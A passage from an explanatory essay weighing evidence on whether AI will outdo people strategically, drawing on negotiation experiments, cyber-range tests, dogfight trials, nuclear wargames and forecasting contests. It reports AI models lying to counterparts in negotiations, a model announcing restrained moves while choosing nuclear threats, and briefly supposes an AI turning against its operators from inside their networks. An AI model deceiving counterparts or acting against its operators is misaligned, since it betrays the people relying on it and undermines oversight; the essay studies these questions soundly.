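Still, skill clearly matters, since the coached debaters had about twice the effect of ordinary workers. And the argument for a loss of human strategic advantage requires only that AI get better results than people, as it does in text, whether or not intelligence is the cause.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that arguing about policy is a mild form of manipulation. Getting an engineer to betray an employer would take weeks of contact with someone who has a lot to lose and colleagues to consult. Scams are a closer comparison, and AI has so far only matched people at those.

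### Measuring who wins a negotiation

A negotiator needs the agreement of another side that can usually refuse. Each side's walk-away value is what it would get if the talks failed. Its surplus is what it gets from the deal minus its walk-away value, and its share is its surplus divided by the two sides' combined surplus.

Suppose Carla is selling a boat. Someone else has offered her $12,000, and Dan could buy an equally good boat elsewhere for $15,000. The $3,000 difference is the total surplus. If Dan buys Carla's boat for $13,000, her surplus is $1,000 and his is $2,000, so she gets a third of the total. An even split would put the price at $13,500.

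Now suppose Dan is good enough to take 60 percent of the surplus. He pays $13,200, so his skill has cost Carla $300. If another buyer then offers her $14,000, the total surplus shrinks to $1,000. Dan still takes 60 percent of it, but he now pays $14,400. The new offer is worth $1,200 to Carla, four times what she lost to Dan's skill. This illustrates premise 4 on a small scale, since it shows that a weak negotiator with good alternatives can do better than a strong one without them.

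### People against AI negotiators

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with business students who had just finished an MBA course on negotiation at an elite American university. In one exercise, students negotiated the sale of a property to GPT-5, with only the price at issue. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus on average. The main analysis covered 68 sessions. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so its role may explain part of its advantage.

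In the other exercise, a recruiter and a job candidate had to agree on several terms of a job offer. GPT-5 took 46.2 percent and the students 53.8 percent. With only 40 sessions, the difference from an even split was not statistically significant.

Shared interests are one possible reason GPT-5 lost its lead. Splitting a fixed surplus is zero-sum, but a job offer leaves room for trades. If the candidate cares most about the location and the recruiter about the starting date, each can concede the point that matters less to them, and both gain. A negotiator who is good at finding such trades also improves the deal for the other side.

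In another PieArena exercise, which had no contests between people and AI, pairs of students reached deals with 87 percent of the largest possible total surplus on average, while pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96 percent. A difference that large could leave a student better off negotiating with an AI than with a classmate, even with the smaller share. If the largest possible total is $100,000, two students who split theirs evenly get $43,500 each. A student who took 46 percent of a $96,000 total with an AI would get about $44,200.

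Bluffing may also be less useful in negotiations over several issues, because two sides that mislead each other about what they want will miss good trades. When AI models in PieArena negotiated with each other, many lied more often when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying, as judged by another model, was 50 percent in price-only negotiations and 23 percent in those over several issues.

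However, the two exercises with people also differed in preparation and setting. The students had a lesson on exactly this kind of problem before the job negotiation, which they did as a take-home assignment instead of in class. Nobody has separated the effect of shared interests from the effect of better preparation.

A newer trial found that people did slightly better against an AI than against each other. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 participants, mostly students at the University of Osaka, played a game in which two players divide 100 points. The first player proposes a split. If the second player rejects it, they propose another, and if the first player rejects that, the first player makes a final offer. If the final offer is rejected, both get nothing. Each rejection reduces the value of the points to 60 percent of its previous level for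 the first player and 40 percent for the second.

Two players who cared only about their own points could work out the result backwards:

1. In the last round, the first player could demand all 100 points, by then worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36.
2. In the middle round, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, which are worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 to the first player. The second player would keep 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.
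3. The first player can therefore open by offering just 16, and the second player gains nothing by refusing.

Real people reject such offers as unfair and almost never make them. GPT-5.4 didn't make them either. When it went first against people, in the version where only the human player's points counted for money, it offered 40 points in 128 of 130 games. People going first earned an average of 56.3 points against it, compared with 51.4 against another person, partly because they offered the AI less than they offered each other. People going second earned an average of 36.7 points against it and 38.0 against a person.

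This trial doesn't show how well an AI set up to bargain hard would do. The model ran on its default settings and kept no memory between games, while the people playing it learned to make lower offers. Its opening offer was also quite sensible, since an offer of 16 would probably have led to many more rejections. Most commercial AI negotiators work for someone, which may help them. In another version of the game, where the AI's earnings could go to a participant, people accepted 98 percent of its unequal offers instead of 86 percent.

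Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found people and AI about equally good at bargaining. They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, each person valuing the colours differently, and then gave AI models the same starting chips. In the medium version of the game, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible gain, and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent.

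But people and models played only within their own groups, so the result compares how well each group cooperates and doesn't show who would win a contest between them. The groups also used different methods. GPT-4o proposed trades that gave the other side a good deal, and other copies usually accepted. A human opponent might have exploited that generosity. The models date from 2024, and even a simple program written for the game did better than both groups, with up to 80 percent, so a more skilful player had plenty of room to improve on their results.

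The evidence on negotiation is weaker and less consistent than the evidence on persuasion. One AI model clearly got better prices than trained people, but in the other direct contests people did about as well as the AI. All of these negotiations were short and had a fixed set of terms to agree on. In real negotiations, a negotiator can also look for another buyer or bring in a third party.

### Losing without noticing

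Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents did all the bargaining on people's behalf. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged goods in only one of the markets, an all-Opus one, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

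Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bicycle went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

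The employees didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out near 4, but people were about equally satisfied with the two models' deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. They made these judgements after seeing their results from all four markets.

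These were contests between two AI systems, so they don't show that either model would outmatch a person. A stronger model also doesn't always win against other AI systems. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one took more of the surplus. This pattern didn't hold between companies, and Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller even though it was highly capable in general. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

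A loss-making contract eventually shows up in the accounts, but a seller may never notice that a price was a tenth too low. This matters for premise 4, because people have to know they are losing before they can do anything about it. A chess player who loses every game can ask for a head start or stop playing. But if the $38 sale had been the one that counted, the bicycle's owner would have had no reason to complain, because the $65 sale would have existed only in another copy of the market. Someone in this position won't look for a better agent or ask a regulator for help, and may recommend the weaker agent to friends. If this happened in thousands of sales a day, a large amount of money could change hands without anyone feeling cheated.

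The same problem affects persuasion, since people who can't tell true claims from false ones don't know when to stop listening. In both cases, the loss is hard to detect from inside one conversation and much easier to detect by comparing many. Anthropic found the price gap by selling the same goods several times with different agents. A consumer group could do something similar by sending test buyers with identical instructions to the same sellers, and a company could occasionally have a second agent negotiate the same purchase. Either method would catch a consistent disadvantage in common transactions, but not in a merger or a peace treaty, which the parties negotiate only once.

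## Hacking and war

In hacking and war, unlike in negotiation, a side that is attacked has to defend itself whether or not it wants to take part. The effect of better AI on the outcome depends on whether the attacker or the defender gains more from it.

### A hardened network with nobody on guard

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK AI Security Institute, which built the simulation, reported that the model completed all the steps in three of its ten attempts and an average of 22 steps per attempt.

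The institute then built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, a network called Zero Energy with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

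OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulations. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

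Several conditions favoured the attacker. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that no security team was on duty and that the network was smaller than a typical company's. An early setup error let the models reach internal resources that AISI had meant to keep from them, although neither model obtained login credentials. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

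The missing security team matters most for judging strategic skill. Zero Energy had strong defences, but nobody was watching them. In 15 hours, an alert team might have noticed the intruder, disconnected machines and changed passwords, and the model would have had to anticipate their moves. AISI has said that its earlier simulations also lacked any penalty for setting off alarms. The test is therefore strong evidence that AI can beat defences prepared in advance, but much weaker evidence that it can beat people who respond to its attack.

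But many organisations have nobody watching their systems at night, and attackers can choose their targets. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts.

Tests on real software and hardware gave more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges and 39 percent of hard ones, compared with 14 percent and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

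But attackers don't always need elite skills. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. They mostly used simple methods, such as logging in with credentials left exposed.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

An AI that finds flaws in software can help attackers break in and defenders repair the flaws.

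AI has made finding security flaws much easier. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in November 2026 that attackers can now discover and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale "that was once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Repairs have sped up too. Martin quotes Horne as saying that major suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in October.

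After a flaw is found, someone still has to confirm the report, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Then every user has to install the repair, which a hospital may delay because it would have to switch off a scanner. Defenders can sometimes use a temporary block to protect systems until a repair is ready. The security firm Miggo said it had one working against a flaw called React2Shell within 55 minutes, five days before a permanent fix was available, EconoTimes reports.

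Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. If an attacker's agent crashes a machine, the attacker loses little. A company that lets an agent change its live systems might shut down its own business, so managers want to approve each change, which slows the defence.

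For months, officials saw record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks. Then, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used known weaknesses, and their tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far, most of the damage has come from an advantage in quantity, though the Zero Energy runs suggest that an advantage in quality is possible.

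### When more skill helps the defender

If AI improves both attack and defence, attackers don't necessarily gain. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions (*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, 2019), extra investment by both sides favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with the same probability p, independently of each other, and the defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find before anyone attacks. Attackers can use a flaw if they find it, which has probability p, and the defenders have not found and repaired it, which has probability 1 − rp. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore

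100 × p × (1 − rp).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair 80% | If they repair half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 50 |

When attackers and defenders are both poor at finding flaws, an improvement on both sides mostly gives attackers flaws that the defenders have missed, but defenders miss almost nothing once both sides are very good. If each side finds a share p of the flaws and defenders repair a share r of those they find, the number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1/(2r). Defenders who repair everything they find therefore start to benefit from further improvement once each side finds half the flaws. If they repair half or less of what they find, every improvement helps the attackers.

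The speed of repairs matters at least as much as the quality of the AI. But if attacker and defender each independently find 90 percent of 100 flaws, the attacker will still have about nine usable flaws on average after the defender repairs every flaw it found, and may need only one.

The assumption that the two sides search independently is doubtful. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the side that searches first gains more. A company that checks a program before selling it can remove most of the flaws that an attacker with the same model would find later. It is too late to do this for software already running in power stations and hospitals.

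A small army defending a long border leaves gaps where an equally small invading force can get through. When both armies are larger and the defenders can cover the whole border, the invaders have to fight wherever they cross.

### Dogfights

Military writers distinguish tactics, the skill of winning a particular fight, from strategy, the choice of which fights to have and what to gain from them. The best evidence that AI can beat people in combat is about tactics.

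In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, a program by Heron Systems finished ahead of seven other companies' programs and then faced a human F-16 pilot in a simulator. The pilot, call sign "Banger", had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors. The program won 5–0 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, or 15–0 according to Scharre.

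Scharre argues that the program won by fighting differently from humans, without being taught to. It discovered the head-on shots that training rules forbid. These shots are reckless for a person, but the program had the precision and reaction speed to make them work.

Speed explains only part of AI agents' advantage in games. OpenAI's researchers delayed OpenAI Five's reactions in Dota 2 by 200 milliseconds to match human players, and it still excelled in team fights. Scharre attributes such victories partly to attention, because the agents could take in the whole map at once and synchronize their attacks precisely.

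He also describes a weakness that matters more for strategy, which is that agents in StarCraft II and Dota 2 relied heavily on their superiority in small fights, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning. A system that learns by trial and error often settles for an adequate strategy that is easy to find, and an agent that wins most of its skirmishes gets little practice at anything else.

Since 2020, the work has moved from simulators to real aircraft:

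- In 2023, AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots were aboard the AI's aircraft, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).
- In May 2024, an AI-controlled F-16 carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed jet, Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports.
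- In 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*.
- In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising.

These flights show that AI can control a real fighter and find a target with the aircraft's own sensors. Unlike the 2020 contest, they were meant to test the technology, not to settle whether people or machines fight better.

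By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step was combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. At longer range, pilots fire missiles at opponents they can't see, so they rely less on split-second aim and more on guessing what the other side is doing.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

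Strategy is harder to test than tactics because researchers can't stage repeated wars as they can dogfights. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a simulation in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model went through three steps:

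1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's intentions.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intention publicly and chose an action privately. The two did not have to match.

The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked them on a numerical scale with a maximum of 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew it was unintended.

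The models often misled each other. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, which gave opponents reason to trust it. At higher levels of conflict, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. On turn 40 of one game, it announced a display of nuclear readiness (ranked at 175) and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike (ranked at 850).

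Success depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline:

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. When there was a deadline, it became far more aggressive as defeat approached. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would not use nuclear weapons because it had seldom carried out its threats. GPT-5.2 then ordered a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had read GPT-5.2's record correctly, but that record no longer predicted its behaviour. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal.

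The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in most of their games: Claude in 86 percent, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. They reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. Eight of the available actions were concessions of various sizes, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

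It is hard to call this good strategy. Every one of Payne's games had a winner, even those that ended in a nuclear strike, but a real government might much prefer losing some territory to winning that way. A victory in these games is therefore not always the kind of better outcome that Premise 2 is about.

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating wargames between AI models as evidence about war between people. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so games between models provide evidence only about models. Payne accepts much of this and presents his work as a study of "machine psychology".

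Panda and Reddie also suggest, though they admit this is uncertain, that the escalation came partly from the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to back down or accept defeat. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. They keep their doubts for private meetings, which seldom appear in the training data. If Panda and Reddie are right, different training could make the models more restrained.

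No human played in any of the 21 games, so the study cannot show whether AI is better or worse than people at handling a crisis. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who compared AI models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, but this difference in behaviour doesn't show who would have done better. To test that, researchers would need to have experienced human staffs and AI systems play against each other with the same information, and judge the state of each country at the end.

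### Would war defeat a perfect strategist?

Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that an AI would win few easy victories even if it became a far better strategist than any general.

Weisiger argues in part that enemies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. In 1940, Germany conquered France by deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. Weisiger writes that an AI might identify the best gamble available, but it would still be taking a risk.

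Prepared defences also limit what cleverness can achieve. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, so defenders spread out, take cover and give up ground slowly. Even the best plan for getting through them involves heavy losses. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz described another limit he called friction, the breakdowns, bad weather and misunderstood orders that disrupt good plans as well as bad ones.

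Factories would also limit how much an army that relied on AI could do, because it would need constant replacements. Any weapon that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the enemy's main target. In Ukraine, each side answered the other's drones with jamming equipment and nets. Even a victory on the battlefield may not bring the political result the winner wanted, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

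The argument from unpredictability has two weaknesses. Randomizing one's moves, as in matching pennies, protects a player only against moves the player knows about, and an inventive enemy may have others. An AI can also lose some battles and still win a war. A side that wins 55 percent of many small engagements can build up a large advantage, provided it can replace what it loses.

Better information can also make a gamble less risky. A German commander who could read French orders in 1940 would have known whether the deception was still working. Hacking could provide such information, and Weisiger considers it the most plausible area for AI to greatly outperform people. He expects existing precautions to limit the damage, including air gaps, which physically separate important systems from other networks. Zero Energy had no internet connection either, but the models started with access to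 the network, so their success doesn't show that they could have crossed an air gap.

His points about defence and supply are harder to answer, because intelligence alone doesn't produce shells or replace drones. But they apply mainly to wars between advanced militaries. Weisiger expects a growing gap between armies that use AI well and armies that don't, and most countries are not great powers. Nuclear weapons protect the few states that have them, as long as hiding the weapons remains easier than finding them.

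The essay also assumes that countries use AI as a tool to fight each other. An AI that turned against its operators would start inside their networks, with no front line to break through. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. But Cortés didn't need such a message, because the Tlaxcalans believed that helping him served their interests.

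If defence stays strong, it protects whoever already holds territory. Weisiger expects well-supplied positions that use advanced AI to become even harder to take. Today people hold the power stations, factories and weapons, so strong defence favours them. But an AI with its own well-supplied base, like the one Karnofsky imagines, would have the same protection, and people would have to attack prepared defences to dislodge it.

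## Planning over years in an unpredictable world

Weisiger's point that even a perfect strategist would often guess wrong applies in peacetime too. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a similar, more general argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and software engineering. But they expect extra intelligence to help much less with running a company or a country, because the results of those decisions are so far in the future.

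A planning horizon is the time until the results a plan aims for. Picking shares to maximise next week's return has a short planning horizon, while choosing a strategy to maximise a company's value over ten years has a long one. This differs from METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task takes a person, because a ten-year strategy may take only an afternoon to write.

Barak and Edelman expect prediction errors to grow as forecasts reach further ahead, until a simple rule does as well as the most sophisticated model. They also think machines will have trouble learning from rewards that arrive years later, and they cite Swedish data in which chief executives have lower cognitive scores than doctors. They consider their claims more likely true than false, but not proven. If they are right, premise 2 is weaker for long-term planning, where Bostrom's "strategizing" superpower is supposed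 to matter most.

### How quickly errors grow

Suppose a forecaster knows a storm's position to within 1 kilometre, and the error doubles every day. After t days it is 2^t kilometres. If the forecast stops being useful at 128 kilometres, it lasts seven days. A forecaster whose measurements are a thousand times finer starts with an error of one metre, and gets about 17 days. Measurements a million times finer give about 27. In general, if errors double every d days, measuring k times more finely adds

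d × log₂(k)

days of useful forecast, and log₂(1,000) is almost exactly 10. Each further day requires halving the starting error again. Beyond the limit, the best forecast is a rule of thumb, such as the average weather for the time of year, and a genius has no advantage in applying it.

The formula also shows that the limit depends on the subject. If errors in a sales forecast double every month, a thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by ten months. But a government already knows roughly how many of its citizens will turn 65 in 2045, because they are all alive today. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, which can be answered well with simple rules, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer. Effort improves forecasts on the questions in between, and much of the dispute is about how large that group is.

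Hurricane forecasting shows what better models can gain in an unpredictable system. AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that Google DeepMind's model, published in August 2026, predicts three days ahead about as well as earlier models predicted two. If errors doubled daily, gaining one day would require halving the error at every range, and gaining ten would require cutting it about a thousandfold. This fits the argument, since an impressive advance in AI extended forecasts by one day.

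But one day can matter a great deal to a city that needs 48 hours to evacuate. Even at five days, the far end of the usual forecast, the model predicted storms' paths up to 30 percent better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to early September, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). It predicted storm strength only as well as the official forecasts did.

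Unlike a hurricane, a rival company might change course because someone has predicted its move, so forecasts of its behavior stay useful for less time. But people also sign contracts and publish timetables, which makes them more predictable than the weather.

### Learning from results that arrive late

Barak and Edelman's second reason concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts according to the reward. Suppose the reward comes only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end. A ten-step plan reaches the reward 60 percent of the time and a 100-step plan 0.6 percent of the time. A 500-step plan succeeds about once in 140 billion attempts, so the system almost never receives a reward to learn from.

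Game-playing programs work around this problem by replaying positions or, like the Generals.io agent, by starting with easier versions of the game. A company can't rerun a merger thousands of times, or practice first on one that takes only a few hours.

Long-term plans take years to show results, which makes it hard to train AI on them by trial and error, but people face the same problem. A chief executive who stays for ten years sees how one ten-year strategy turned out, and still can't easily tell skill from luck. People learn long-range planning mostly from the recorded experience of others, and language models train on the same records. Slow feedback therefore limits how good an AI planner can get, but it doesn't show that people will stay ahead.

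### Doctors and chief executives

The Swedish data, which Barak and Edelman take from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, are scores from tests that men took on entering the army. Barak and Edelman compare occupations by how many standard deviations the average score in each lies above the mean for all the men tested.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
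| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

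The inference is weak because the table shows who gets each job, not how well they do it. Medical schools select largely on grades, which keeps out most people with low scores, but founding or inheriting a firm requires no exam. To find out whether intelligence helps a chief executive, a researcher would have to compare similar companies run by more and less intelligent people.

Even a board that values intelligence highly would seldom choose a leader from the top 0.1 percent in intelligence. Suppose a good leader needs nine independent and equally important traits, including intelligence. If boards could pick the top one in a thousand people by total score, those people would average only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, because hardly anyone is exceptional at everything. This is close to the figure for the heads of large companies. The example also supports part of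 Barak and Edelman's case, since an AI with only intelligence would lack the other eight traits.

The chief executives' own scores suggest the opposite. They rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85, even though running a larger company means predicting more people and probably planning further ahead.

In a footnote, Barak and Edelman consider whether companies would do better with cleverer bosses. They find this implausible, given how much chief executives earn. But in another footnote they say that a chief executive's success and failure can be hard to tell apart even in hindsight, which would make it hard for boards to learn whom to hire. A reader of the essay also questioned which jobs involve long-term planning. Mathematicians may follow a programme of research for decades, while many executives worry about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

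### Forecasting world events

Forecasting contests test the argument more directly. AFP (2026) reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. In the spring, the best AI had come third. De Neufville (2026) warns in *Tetlock Among the Machines* against reading too much into such tournaments, which are less strict than a head-to-head comparison.

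Metaculus also runs a head-to-head comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. It then combines each team's answers, using the median for yes-or-no questions. On such a question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where each probability is the one the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 50 percent and the professionals 61 percent, the bots score about −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every season so far:

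| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two results are statistical ties. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

### A ceiling or a crossing point

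A tie between humans and AI could mean that both have reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, or it could mean that AI has just caught up and will go on to surpass humans.

In the second quarter of 2025, professionals led the bots by 20 points on questions of the same general kind, so the bots were missing a good deal of predictable information and had not yet reached a ceiling. Some of the skill they lacked may have been elementary, such as avoiding overconfidence, which is easier to learn than forecasting better than the best people. If a bot gives 2 percent to something that happens, and the professionals gave it 20 percent, the bot scores 230 points lower than they do on that question. One such mistake in every twelve questions would account for nearly the whole gap.

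The gap then closed by about 19 points in nine months, but by only one more point between spring and summer. The data are too noisy to establish whether this slowdown means progress was levelling off. Wilson's p-value for the summer result, 0.935, implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots may have been several points ahead or behind.

The size of the disagreements is more informative. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would give the same probabilities. In the spring, professionals outscored the bots on 64 percent of the questions, according to Metaculus, but the bots' wins were often larger. The published margin of error implies that the two teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points per question. At least one team, and probably both, therefore fell well short of the best possible forecasts on many questions.

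De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the bots can improve because some of their flaws look easy to fix, such as being unable to open some web pages that people can read. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, so it has less need for the intuition people use as a shortcut.

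The best evidence for a ceiling comes from ForecastBench, another comparison of people and AI. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were probably level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It added that the human level need not be the maximum. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten that price. But a market price pools the knowledge of many traders, some of whom use AI, so failing to beat it doesn't prove that nobody could know more.

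None of this evidence covers horizons as long as those Barak and Edelman had in mind. Metaculus's spring questions were about events up to May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up with superforecasters, but also notes that such short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but it is right about this limit. Sempere (2023) had already warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

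EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million forecasts, made from hours to years ahead, in which collective predictions generally matched how often events happened. That is reassuring about the honesty of the stated probabilities, but it is little evidence of foresight, because someone who gives every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads also matches the frequencies.

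Planners also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

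### A year of running a shop

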